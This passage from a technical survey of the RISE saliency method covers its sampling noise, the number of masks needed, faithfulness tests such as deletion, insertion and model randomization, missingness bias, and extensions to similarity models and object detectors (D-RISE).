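Imagine a model that returns the same score c for every picture. A correct map of it would be completely flat. With binary masks, the RISE estimate for a pixel is

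$$\hat S(\lambda)=\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\,M_i(\lambda)=c\;\frac{\text{number of masks that keep }\lambda}{pN}$$

The expected number of masks that keep the pixel is pN, but the actual number varies from pixel to pixel, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). The standard deviation of the estimate is therefore

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

or c/√N at p = 0.5. With c = 0.9 and 4,000 masks this is 0.014. The map would show blotches, and stretched colours would make them look like findings. RISE's soft masks reduce the noise by about a third, since their values vary less than zeros and ones, but they also make it smooth, so that it looks more like the outline of an object.

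The remedy is to subtract the mean score of the run from each score before weighting the masks:

$$\hat S_{\text{centred}}(\lambda)=\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(I\odot M_i)-\bar f\bigr)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

where f̄ is the average of the N scores. For a constant score every bracket is zero, so the map is exactly flat. This centring requires no further runs of the model. It also moves the value of an unimportant region to about zero, so that regions that lower the score get negative values.

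Centring helps with ordinary scores too. For a region with little effect of its own, and p = 0.5, the noise that differs from pixel to pixel has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m^2+\sigma^2}{N}}\ \text{ without centring, and }\ \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}\ \text{ with it,}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If masked pictures score 0.40 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, then 4,000 masks give noise of 0.0064 without centring and 0.0008 with it. Matching the second figure without centring would take about 260,000 masks.

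How much this matters depends on the size of the score relative to the effects in the map. Hatakeyama and colleagues' map has values from 0.375 to 0.550. If the mean score was around 0.45, the noise from 4,000 masks was 0.007, which is small compared with that range. *GeoXplain*, by contrast, applies RISE to a weather forecasting model whose outputs include air temperature, which is about 250 kelvins at a height of five or six kilometres. With 1,024 binary masks, the uncentred noise would be 250/32, or nearly 8 kelvins. In one of *GeoXplain*'s test cases, smoothing the input fields changes the temperature forecast by only 0.5 kelvins, so uncentred maps would show little but noise.

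*GeoXplain* therefore uses a centred estimator, which divides the covariance of score and visibility by the variance of the visibility:

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_k (S_k-\bar S)(M_i^{(k)}-\bar M_i)}{\sum_k (M_i^{(k)}-\bar M_i)^2}$$

S_k is the score with the k-th mask, and M_i is the visibility of map location i. The estimate is the slope of a straight line fitted to score against visibility. With independent binary masks, it estimates the full difference m_keep − m_hide at any p, without the factor 1 − p.

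### How many masks guarantee a given error?

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that requires no knowledge of the model. If N independent numbers all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses the expected value by t or more is at most 2 exp(−2Nt²). Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues apply it to the product of a similarity score and a mask value. Setting the probability to δ and solving for N gives their Theorem 1:

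$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

For an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and ln 200 is 5.298, so N must be at least 5.298/0.0002, or about 26,500 masks. But the preprint and the journal article both state that the 3,000 masks used in the experiments ensure an error below 0.01 with probability 0.99. Their theorem guarantees only an error below about 0.03 for 3,000 masks at that confidence. For an error of 0.01 and 3,000 masks, the inequality gives an upper bound of 1.10 on the probability of failure, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

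The mistake probably had little effect on their maps, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for values that jump between 0 and 1, and these products vary less. Wickstrøm and colleagues measured the error on ten photographs, using the average of ten runs with 10,000 masks each as the reference, and found it far below the bound. A rough calculation agrees with this. If similarities stay near 0.7 and the mask values have a standard deviation of a third, the average over 3,000 masks has a standard deviation of 0.0043, and 99% of errors fall within 0.011. So 3,000 masks may well achieve roughly the stated accuracy, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

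Two details make the guarantee weaker for a RISE map. First, RISE divides by the mean mask value, which RELAX's formula does not. At p = 0.5 this division doubles every error, so the same guarantee takes four times as many masks, about 106,000. Second, the theorem covers only one pixel at a time. Applying it to all 50,176 pixels at once, by dividing δ by their number, raises RELAX's figure from 26,500 to about 80,600. This correction is too cautious, since neighbouring pixels have nearly the same error. Even so, the number of pixels affects the number of masks much less than the allowed error does, since halving that error quadruples the masks needed.

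Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024), in *REPEAT*, a method that computes RELAX maps several times over to find out which pixels are reliably important, needed a cheaper guarantee. They masked 1,000 photographs 1,000 times each and found that the similarities stayed between a = 0.5 and b = 0.84. Their new bound multiplies the old one by this range:

$$N\ \ge\ (b-a)\,\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

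They report that an error of 0.035 with 95% confidence requires 1,258 masks, and then accept an error of 0.04 to reduce this to about 1,000. With the stated a and b, however, the formula gives 512 masks for an error of 0.035. The reported figure is close to the result for a = 0, which is the correct lower limit because a mask that hides the pixel adds zero to that pixel's total, however high the similarity is. The formula should also use the square of the range, as Hoeffding's inequality does. With a range of 0.84, the inequality requires about 1,060 masks, so 1,258 is enough but 512 is not. The guarantee still depends on the similarities for new photographs staying below the highest one measured on the first thousand.

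An absolute error is also hard to interpret without knowing the contrast of the map. In one example from the published version of *REPEAT*, the importance values range from roughly 0.79 to 0.81, so an error of 0.03 is larger than the difference between the most and least important pixels. An error that was the same at every pixel would leave the ranking intact, but the bound doesn't rule out errors that reorder the pixels.

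### Comparing independent runs

A more practical check is to make two maps of the same picture from separate sets of masks and correlate them. *GeoXplain* did this on a grid of 18 by 36 cells covering the globe, repeatedly doubling the number of masks from 32 to 1,024. The average correlation between the two maps rose from 0.06 to 0.68. Each run's correlation with its own final map rose from 0.30 to 1.00, but that measure always ends at 1.00 because it compares the final map with itself, so it can't show whether the final map is right.

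The two correlations fit the theory well. Suppose each map is the true map plus independent noise whose variance is proportional to 1/N. The correlation between two maps is then the share of the variance that comes from the true map. A correlation of 0.68 with 1,024 masks means the noise variance is 0.32/0.68 = 0.47 times the true map's variance. With 32 masks the noise variance is 32 times larger, about 15 times the true map's variance, which predicts a correlation of 1/16, or 0.06, the same as the measured value. By the same formula, 4,000 masks would give a correlation of about 0.89, and a correlation of 0.95 would take about 9,200 masks.

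These figures are for one weather model and a grid with 13 times as many cells as RISE's, so they don't apply to photographs, but the method of calculation does. Two short runs are enough for a rough estimate of how many masks a particular model and picture need, whereas the bounds cover the worst case for any model and picture.

### Limits for any masking method

The noise discussed so far comes from one estimator, and a better one might get more information from the same runs. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) examines how much any estimator could get. It treats masking as communication over a noisy channel. The explanation is the message, each masked run conveys a little information about it, and the explanation method has to decode the message from the results.

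In their model only k of the d regions matter, and the method has to identify exactly which ones. The number of possible answers determines the length of the message in bits:

$$H=\log_2\binom{d}{k}$$

If 5 of 49 cells matter, there are about 1.9 million possible answers and H is 21 bits. On a 14 by 14 grid, the same area covers 20 of 196 cells and H rises to 90 bits. A method that uses T runs needs an average of H/T bits from each. The capacity C is the most information a single run can convey on average. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if H/T exceeds C, the probability of a wrong answer approaches one as the problem grows. This holds for any decoding method, even if each mask is chosen using the earlier results. If C were 0.01 bits per run, a value invented for illustration, the coarse grid would need at least about 2,100 runs and the fine grid at least about 9,000.

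This is a reason why finer grids need more masks whatever the algorithm. Conversely, Karakaya and Ercetin prove that an ideal decoder succeeds when H/T is below the capacity. In their experiments, regression procedures like those in LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, failed over a range of budgets where an ideal decoder could succeed, so better decoding could reduce the number of runs needed.

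The theorem applies less directly to RISE. A RISE map can be useful without identifying the exact set of important cells, and many real scores depend a little on almost every cell. The theorem also assumes that the score is a sum of region effects plus noise. It treats interactions between regions as noise, although a network gives the same result each time it processes the same masked picture. Karakaya and Ercetin model these interactions as Gaussian noise, which they describe as the worst case, so the capacity they calculate is a lower bound. Proving that a task is impossible for a real network would require an upper bound, so their query minimums may be too high.

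### Estimators that use fewer runs

RISE is inefficient partly because it estimates each cell's effect separately, so the effects of the other 48 cells act as noise. LIME instead uses a regression to fit all the effects together. If the score were a sum of 49 cell effects, a regression could recover them exactly from 50 suitably different masks, whereas the centred RISE estimate would still have an error of about σ/7. The regression's advantage shrinks when cells interact strongly, because a linear regression cannot account for interactions either.

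Another approach is to spread the masks more evenly over the possible combinations. Independent random masks leave gaps and near-repetitions. Quasi-Monte Carlo sequences are fixed lists of points that cover the possibilities more uniformly, so the error often falls faster than 1/√N. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that a black-box method using such sequences halved the computing time compared with the state of the art.

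Fel's method estimates Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variance of the score comes from each region. The first-order index counts the region's effect on its own, and the total index adds every interaction it takes part in:

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f\mid M_i]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)},\qquad T_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f\mid M_{\text{others}})\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

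With binary masks and p = 0.5, the numerator of the first fraction is a quarter of the squared Banzhaf value. In the three-region example, the first-order index is 0.87 for A and 0.06 for B. The total indices are 0.94 and 0.13, so about half of B's total index comes from its interaction with A.

The total index helps with the two Pomeranians, where RISE does not distinguish dogs that are substitutes from dogs that each add 0.4. If the dogs are substitutes, each has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. If each adds 0.4, both indices are 1/2. A gap between the two indices shows that the dogs interact, but not whether they are substitutes or both are required, since the indices are the same in those two cases.

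The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, measures any statistical dependence between a cell's visibility and the score. To estimate it, one fills a table K with the similarity of every pair of masks at that cell and a table L with the similarity of every pair of scores, subtracts the row and column means with a matrix J, and computes

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K\,J\,L\,J)}{(N-1)^2}$$

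where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the similarity of two numbers is simply their product, HSIC is the square of the covariance that underlies the centred RISE map. With a more sensitive measure of similarity it compares the whole distribution of scores with the cell kept and hidden. Suppose the score is always 0.5 with a cell hidden and either 0.2 or 0.8, equally often, with the cell kept. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so RISE finds no effect, but HSIC does.

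HSIC computes the values for all cells from the same runs, as RISE does. The usual design for total Sobol indices takes d + 2 runs for every sampled point, which is 51 on a grid of 49 cells, so an evenly spread sample has to make up for many extra runs. Neither HSIC nor total Sobol indices show the sign of a region's effect. Both give positive values to regions that lower the score as well as those that raise it, while a centred RISE map gives negative values to regions that lower it.

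## How faithful are RISE maps to the classifier they explain?

With enough masks, a RISE map converges to the average amount each region adds to the score of a half-grey picture. But users want to know which regions the classifier relied on in the intact photograph, and a map is faithful to the extent that it ranks regions by that reliance. Users can't judge faithfulness by looking at the map. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues point out in *Unifying VXAI* (2025) that people who see an unexpected heat map can't tell whether the explanation method or the classifier is at fault. They reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and found no standard procedure and no consensus on what to measure.

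### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two automatic tests along with RISE. Deletion removes pixels in order of saliency and measures how quickly the score falls:

1. Run the classifier on the whole image and note the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set a fixed number of the most salient pixels to zero, run the classifier again and note the new probability.
3. Repeat with the next most salient pixels until none are left.
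4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

A good map ranks the most important pixels first, so the probability drops sharply early on and the area under the probability curve is small. Insertion instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most salient first. A good map then makes the probability rise early, so a larger area is better.

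The three-region classifier from earlier gives 0.8 with A and B visible, 0.5 with A but not B, and 0.1 otherwise. Deleting the regions in RISE's order, A, B, C, gives scores of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and an area of 0.22. The reverse order gives 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and an area of 0.58. Both tests depend only on the order of the regions. The value of 0.375 that RISE gives to the irrelevant region C therefore does not worsen its result, and a map that exaggerated the gap between A and B tenfold would score the same.

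Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant value because blurring a small region removes too little. A good classifier can often infer the missing detail from the surroundings and the coarse shapes that survive the blur. For insertion, they start from a blurred image because the first pixels restored to a plain canvas form a shape with hard edges, such as an oval patch that the classifier might label a balloon. Starting from a blurred image reduces this problem, and they report that it gives every method a higher insertion score.

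Researchers now use the tests beyond image classifiers. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies them to explanations of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text together, by removing and restoring its input tokens.

### The results of 2018

On the ImageNet validation photographs, RISE came first in both tests on both networks, even ahead of Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
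|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding square | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |

These averages hardly depend on which masks are drawn. Over three repeated runs on ResNet50, RISE's insertion score had a standard deviation of 0.0006. But LIME used only 1,000 model evaluations per image, while RISE used 8,000 on ResNet50, so the table doesn't show which black-box method works best for a given number of evaluations.

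Insertion scores are better for ResNet50, but every deletion score is better for VGG16, so Petsiuk and colleagues are only partly right that the values are better for ResNet50, the more accurate classifier. A classifier that gives lower probabilities has a lower curve in both tests, regardless of the map, so we can use the scores to rank methods on one network, but not to compare networks.

Their third test, the pointing game, measures how well the maps agree with people. Annotators have drawn a box around each object, and a map scores a hit if its most salient pixel lies inside a box of the right class. On VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, RISE hit 87.33% of the time with VGG16, compared with 80.00% for the best white-box method. With ResNet50 it came third at 88.94%, behind CAM at 90.60%. CAM is a forerunner of Grad-CAM that works only on networks with a particular kind of final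 layer. On the harder COCO collection, RISE again led with VGG16 (50.71%) and trailed CAM with ResNet50 (55.58% against 58.4%).

Petsiuk and colleagues stress that a hit in the pointing game is evidence of faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the object. Hits are also easy to get by chance when the object's box covers much of the image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) ran the game on 1,000 ImageNet photographs whose boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61. RISE scored 0.82 on ResNet-50, tied with a plain gradient map for last among eleven methods, while Grad-CAM scored 0.98 and the sliding square 0.95.

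Grad-CAM leads partly because the boxes are large. On one transformer it scored 1.00, yet only 51% of its map's total value lay within the exact outline of the object. Nishankar and colleagues did not calculate this share for RISE. They found RISE among the four most stable methods on each of their eight networks, meaning that small changes to a photograph altered its maps relatively little. The ranking of methods in the pointing game had an average correlation of only 0.35 between networks, so results from one network are a poor guide to results from another.

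### RISE in recent comparisons

RISE no longer leads the insertion test. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on photographs that ResNet-101 classifies correctly. RISE scored 0.622, about the same as the HSIC method (0.625) and well above plain gradients (0.466). Greedy search scored 0.841. It divides the image into 64 regions, picks the one that gives the highest score on its own, then keeps adding whichever remaining region gives the highest score until all are ranked. This takes about 4,100 runs of the classifier per image, roughly what RISE used for VGG16 in 2018. Greedy search's high score is partly due to its design, because it builds the same sequence of images that the insertion test uses.

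*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* uses RISE as a control and compares it with a method suited to each network. That method is Grad-CAM for three of the networks and Attention Rollout for the vision transformer ViT-Tiny. Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate each patch's contribution. One task was to recognise defect patterns in maps of semiconductor wafers. The other was to tell good products from defective ones in photographs from the MVTec AD collection.

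| Images and network | Deletion, suited method | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, suited method | Insertion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers, ResNet18 | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.531 | 0.858 |
| Wafers, DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.501 | 0.823 |
| Wafers, Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.480 | 0.823 |
| Wafers, ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.689 | 0.818 |
| Products, ResNet18 | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 |
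| Products, DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| Products, Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| Products, ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.792 |

On the wafers, RISE scored best in every comparison, and its scores were similar across all four networks. The large differences between the suited methods therefore came mostly from the methods rather than the networks. Results on the products were mixed. RISE did much worse than Grad-CAM in deletion on all three networks but better in insertion on two of them. Its maps also overlapped the true defects more than Grad-CAM's did on all three. Finer mask grids of 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 cells did not consistently improve the results, although with the usual 4,000 masks they would also have produced noisier maps.

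Filling masked areas with zeros may explain part of the contrast. In a wafer map, zero is the normal value outside the wafer, so a masked wafer map still resembles a real one. In a photograph of leather or a metal nut, a blank patch may look like damage. If the classifier treated it as damage, it would give a high probability of "defective" under almost any mask, and RISE would have little variation in scores with which to rank pixels. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two experiments also differ in other ways, including pretraining and image size.

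*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* reports that in pathology, too, researchers have used RISE mainly to compare explanation methods, and that it has remained a research tool because it requires so much computation.

### Does the score react to the content or to the mask?

The main objection to RISE is that masked images are unlike the images the classifier was trained on, so a change in score may be caused by the grey patches themselves rather than by the loss of what they cover.

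Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, illustrate this with a brain scan. Their classifier correctly finds a tumour in the full scan. When they black out irrelevant parts and leave the tumour in view, the answer flips to "healthy". The errors are systematic: over many scans, masking shifts the predictions towards "healthy", even when the masks spare the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be. Such a distortion is known as missingness bias. The usual measure of it compares how often the classifier predicts each class c on masked inputs and on clean ones:

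$$\text{bias}=\sum_c P_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{masked}}(c)}{P_{\text{clean}}(c)}$$

Suppose a classifier calls half of the clean scans healthy, but 90% of the masked ones. The bias is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, and it would be zero if the frequencies had not changed. A positive value does not always indicate an error, because some masks cover the tumour itself, and "healthy" is then a reasonable answer.

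Some kinds of bias do not change how a RISE map ranks pixels. If a grey patch lowered the score by the same amount wherever it lay, every pixel's value would fall equally. Bias distorts the map when the patch's effect depends on its position. A patch that cuts across the outline of a dog creates a new outline, while a patch on clear sky may change very little. A very strong bias is also harmful, because nearly all masked images then get the same answer.

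The problem seems worse for convolutional networks. In examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), ResNet-50 assigns partly masked photographs to plausible but wrong classes. Vision transformers classify the same photographs correctly when the experimenters drop the hidden tokens instead of greying them out. These examples support the token-based variant of RISE, but a built-in way to handle missing inputs doesn't guarantee low bias. Sridhar and colleagues found that the built-in method in XGBoost, a popular program for tabular data, could make the bias worse on two medical datasets.

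### Judging a masking method by a masking test

Deletion shares this weakness with RISE because both measure how the classifier reacts to grey patches. If greying out a car's wheel made the car look like a boat, RISE would mark the wheel as important and deletion would confirm it, even if the classifier ignored the wheel in the intact photograph. The wafer results are open to the same doubt because both tests used the same zero fill as RISE.

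The circularity is only partial, since RISE scored poorly on deletion for the product photographs even with the same fill. The 2018 insertion result is stronger evidence than the deletion result because the insertion test used a blur that RISE had not used, and RISE still scored clearly better than the other methods. But half-blurred photographs are also off-distribution.

The choice of fill can change which explanation method ranks best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares rankings of explanation methods under nine fills. Deletion rankings varied too much with the fill to be reliable on either a ResNet50 or a vision transformer. Insertion rankings were steadier on the ResNet50 but less so on the transformer. On the wafers, replacing zeros with a blur raised the deletion score of Attention Rollout on ViT-Tiny from 0.221 to 0.693, which moved the method from best of the four suited methods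 to second worst.

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the mismatch by retraining the classifier. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes a saliency map for every training and test image and replaces the most salient pixels with a constant. It then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on altered images, a loss of accuracy reflects missing information. Removing the pixels that a good explanation method marks as most salient should reduce accuracy more than removing pixels at random.

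However, ROAR tests a different network from the one that the maps explain. If the original classifier recognises cars by the asphalt, correct maps will mark the asphalt. Once the asphalt is removed, the retrained network can learn to recognise the cars themselves, in which case its accuracy hardly falls and ROAR scores the correct maps poorly. The retrained network can also learn the class from the shape of the removed area. ROAR is also impractical for RISE at full scale, because using 8,000 masks for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images would take more than ten billion runs of the classifier before retraining.

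Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper correction that leaves the classifier as it is and adjusts only its output. If z is the list of raw class scores, their method, MCal, replaces it with

$$z'=Wz+b$$

and fits the matrix W and the vector b so that the prediction for a masked input agrees with the prediction for the clean one. On brain scans, this improved the explanations of LIME and SHAP according to a test that keeps only the most important parts of the input. That test also relies on masking, and the experiment did not include RISE. The fitting target is questionable too, since it rewards the corrected classifier for answering "tumour" even when the mask covers the tumour. With 1,000 classes, W and b have about a million entries, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that so many can overfit.

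### Blurring, infilling and switching off activations

Blurring the hidden regions avoids hard edges and unnatural colours. But the experiments above show that a blur may leave enough evidence for the classifier to recognise what the blur was meant to hide, especially if the evidence is a compact cluster of defects. A region can then look unimportant merely because the blur did not hide it.

Infilling replaces the hidden region with realistic content, usually generated by a second neural network. The masked image looks more like a photograph, but the result depends on what the second network generates. If it restores a dog's hidden ear, the classifier's score stays high and the ear appears not to matter. The map therefore shows which regions contain something that can't be predicted from their surroundings.

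In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) tested whether infilling helps methods that train a network to produce the mask. They drew boxes from the resulting maps and counted how often these failed to match human-drawn boxes. For a fixed classifier, the error was 36.1% without infilling, 36.2% with a blur, and 39.4% and 39.6% with two infilling networks. One of the infilling networks did slightly better than no infilling on a measure that favours small boxes from which the classifier can still recognise the object. The evidence for infilling is therefore weak, but also indirect, because agreement with human boxes is not the same as faithfulness to the classifier and the experiment did not use random masks.

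*Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) leaves the image intact and switches off the parts of the network that process the hidden regions, so no fill is needed. Its program for convolutional networks, ConvAD, passes the mask through the network along with the image. At each convolution, it calculates what share of the area feeding into each position is visible. Where that share is at or below a threshold, it sets the activations to zero so that the region doesn't affect later layers. If nothing is hidden, the network provably gives its usual output.

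To test ConvAD, Chanchal and colleagues looked for the smallest sets of pixels that were enough for a network to recognise a photograph's class. They used three networks, three explanation methods and 150 photographs from each of three collections. They then pasted each set onto 100 single-colour backgrounds and counted how often the network still gave the same class. By this measure, the sets found with ConvAD were on average 30 to 40% more robust than those found by other means. Among the alternatives, no fill colour was consistently best.

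One example is a photograph of an ibex. With each of four fills, the search found a set of pixels that the network classified as an ibex although it contained no part of the animal. Only the set found with ConvAD overlapped the ibex. Greedy search looks for pixels that quickly raise the score, and this example shows that under the wrong fill, such pixels may have nothing to do with the object.

ConvAD has not been tested with RISE, and combining them would be awkward. Some convolutions straddle the border between a visible and a hidden region, so their activations mix the two. Chanchal and colleagues list scattered random patches, like those in RISE, among the cases where this mixing occurs. ConvAD also works only on convolutional networks and needs access to their internals, so RISE would no longer be a black-box method if it used ConvAD.

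### What happens when the model's weights are random?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test without masking, called the model randomization test. A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights do. The experimenter computes a map for the trained network, replaces the weights with random numbers and computes the map again. The experimenter can randomize all the weights at once, one layer after another, or only a single layer. If the two maps look alike, the method is no use for finding out what the network learned.

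Some popular methods failed to reflect the network they were meant to explain. According to the 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Adebayo and colleagues found that the crisp, detailed maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method, did not depend on the network's weights or training data. The maps could look convincing because they resembled the photograph.

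The verdict on guided backpropagation is disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the test, and uses pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the experimenter knows which object each map should mark. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because its maps marked the right object and differed from those of a random network. The paper still accepts that an explanation must depend on the model.

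RISE is very unlikely to fail the way guided backpropagation did, because the photograph affects a RISE map only through the model's scores. *GeoXplain* reports that randomizing its weather models removed the learned structure from the maps, although it tested only nine variants and calls the results preliminary. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) ran a similar test on S-RISE, a version of RISE for face recognition. Loading the network with weights from an unrelated vision task turned the maps into nonsense, so S-RISE does not simply highlight the middle of every face.

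Anyone who repeats the test with RISE should use new masks for the second map or subtract the mean score. A random network may give nearly the same score to every masked image, and its map would then be mostly sampling noise. Reusing the masks would put part of that noise in both maps and make them look more alike than they are.

Passing the test shows that a map depends on what the network learned, but not that the map is right. A map with its values reversed, so that the least important region looked the most important, would also pass. Passing also does not answer the off-distribution objection, because randomizing the weights destroys the trained network's reactions to grey patches too. The pictures with two objects would allow a stricter check of RISE. If a network that had learned to name the digit also reacted to grey patches over the shape, its RISE map would mark the shape, and the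 experimenter would know that this was wrong.

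## What changes when the model compares two inputs?

A face recognition system or an image search engine returns a similarity between two images, not a class probability. The obvious way to apply RISE is to mask one image, leave the other whole and use their similarity as the score:

$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[s(A\odot M,\,B)\mid M(\lambda)=1\bigr]$$

The experimenter masks image A, the explained input, and leaves B, the reference input, whole. As long as B is fixed, the similarity varies only with A, so the earlier formulas for noise and for the number of masks apply unchanged, although every value in the map now depends on B.

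Suppose A shows a dog next to a car and has the made-up embedding (3, 4), in which the dog contributes the 3 and the car the 4. One reference photograph shows only a dog, with the embedding (1, 0), and another shows only a car, with the embedding (0, 1). The cosine similarities are:

| Visible in A | Similarity to the dog photograph | Similarity to the car photograph |
|---|---|---|
| dog and car | 0.6 | 0.8 |
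| dog only | 1 | 0 |
| car only | 0 | 1 |

When the dog photograph is the reference, hiding the car raises the similarity from 0.6 to 1, so the car lowers the similarity. When the car photograph is the reference, the same car raises it. The saliency map for A therefore depends on the reference. A region can also lower a class probability, as a cow next to a sheep may lower the probability of "sheep". But unlike a class probability, which refers to a named class, a similarity of 0.6 doesn't identify what the two images share.

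The designer of a pairwise method must choose which image to mask, how to weight each mask, and how to treat regions that lower the similarity score.

The number of network runs depends on which image is masked. Suppose a search returns 20 results for a query photograph. Masking the query N times gives N embeddings, and comparing each of them with all 20 results takes almost no time, so N runs yield 20 maps of the query. Masking the results instead takes 20N runs, but it shows the user which part of each result matched. If a commercial service returns similarities but not embeddings, every masked pair needs its own request.

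The weight can be a similarity or a distance. Cosine distance gives the same map with the values reversed. Straight-line distance also reverses the direction, but it gives more weight to the same loss of similarity when the images are nearly alike. For embeddings of length one, a fall in similarity from 0.9 to 0.8 increases the straight-line distance by 0.19, while a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 increases it by only 0.08.

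### D-RISE: comparing a detection with its masked version

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) extends RISE to object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they find. Although the extended method, D-RISE, masks only one photograph, it needs a measure of similarity to compare the detector's original detection with its detections on the masked photograph.

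A classifier always returns a probability for "goldfish", whatever the mask. A detector has no fixed output for "the dog in this box". It proposes many boxes for each masked photograph, and they shift from one mask to the next. D-RISE therefore describes each detection by a vector with three parts: the corners of the box L, an objectness score O, which is the probability that the box contains any object at all, and the class probabilities P. The similarity between the original detection d_t and a proposal d_j is

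$$s(d_t,d_j)=\text{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The second factor is the cosine similarity of the class probabilities. For detectors that give no objectness score, D-RISE leaves out the third factor. The weight of a mask is the similarity of the best proposal on the masked photograph, and the map H is the weighted sum of the masks:

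$$w_i=\max_j\, s(d_t,d_j^{\,i}),\qquad H=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,M_i$$

Suppose the original detection is a dog in a box of 100 by 100 pixels. On a masked photograph, one proposal is the same box moved 20 pixels to the right. The two boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the class probabilities have a similarity of 0.9 and the objectness is 0.8, the product is 0.48. A second proposal has exactly the original box, but its highest class probability is for a cat, and the similarity is 0.1. With an objectness of 0.9, its product is 0.09. The mask's weight is the larger product, 0.48.

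Because the factors are multiplied, a proposal must match in both position and class to score well. But a low weight doesn't show whether the box moved, the label changed or the detector missed the object.

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues mostly used 5,000 masks with a 16 by 16 grid and p = 0.5. Explaining all the detections in a photograph took about 70 seconds for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. Some of the maps highlight regions outside the bounding box, such as the ski poles for "skis" and the tap for "sink".

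In the pointing game with YOLOv3 on COCO photographs, the most salient pixel lay inside the object's box 97% of the time for D-RISE, 73% for plain gradients and 52% for Grad-CAM. The comparison was uneven because the two gradient methods explained only the class probability. In YOLOv3, Grad-CAM also effectively displays one feature map that covers several detections, so it highlights every object of a similar kind. D-RISE also led in insertion (0.562 against 0.456 for gradients) and narrowly in deletion, where lower is better (0.0440 against 0.0464), but both tests measured the same similarity that D-RISE uses to weight its masks.

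A test with a planted cue is more convincing. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on photographs in which a coloured dot marked a corner of the box around every fire hydrant. When they moved the dot away from the hydrant, the model falsely detected a hydrant in the background, and the D-RISE map for that detection highlighted the dot. The test follows the same logic as the snow in the husky experiment, but the researchers showed selected examples and did not count how often the maps highlighted the dot.

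An experimenter can replace the original detection in the formula with any box and label, including those of an object that the detector missed. For one missed backpack, the map highlighted the straps, which suggests that the detector responded to them but not strongly enough to report a backpack. Gradient methods can't produce a map for a missed object because there is no output to compute a gradient from.

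Explanations of detectors remain less studied than those of classifiers. In their review *Explaining What Machines See*, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) count D-RISE among the notable methods but describe the research as relatively scarce.

### Similarity-based saliency maps

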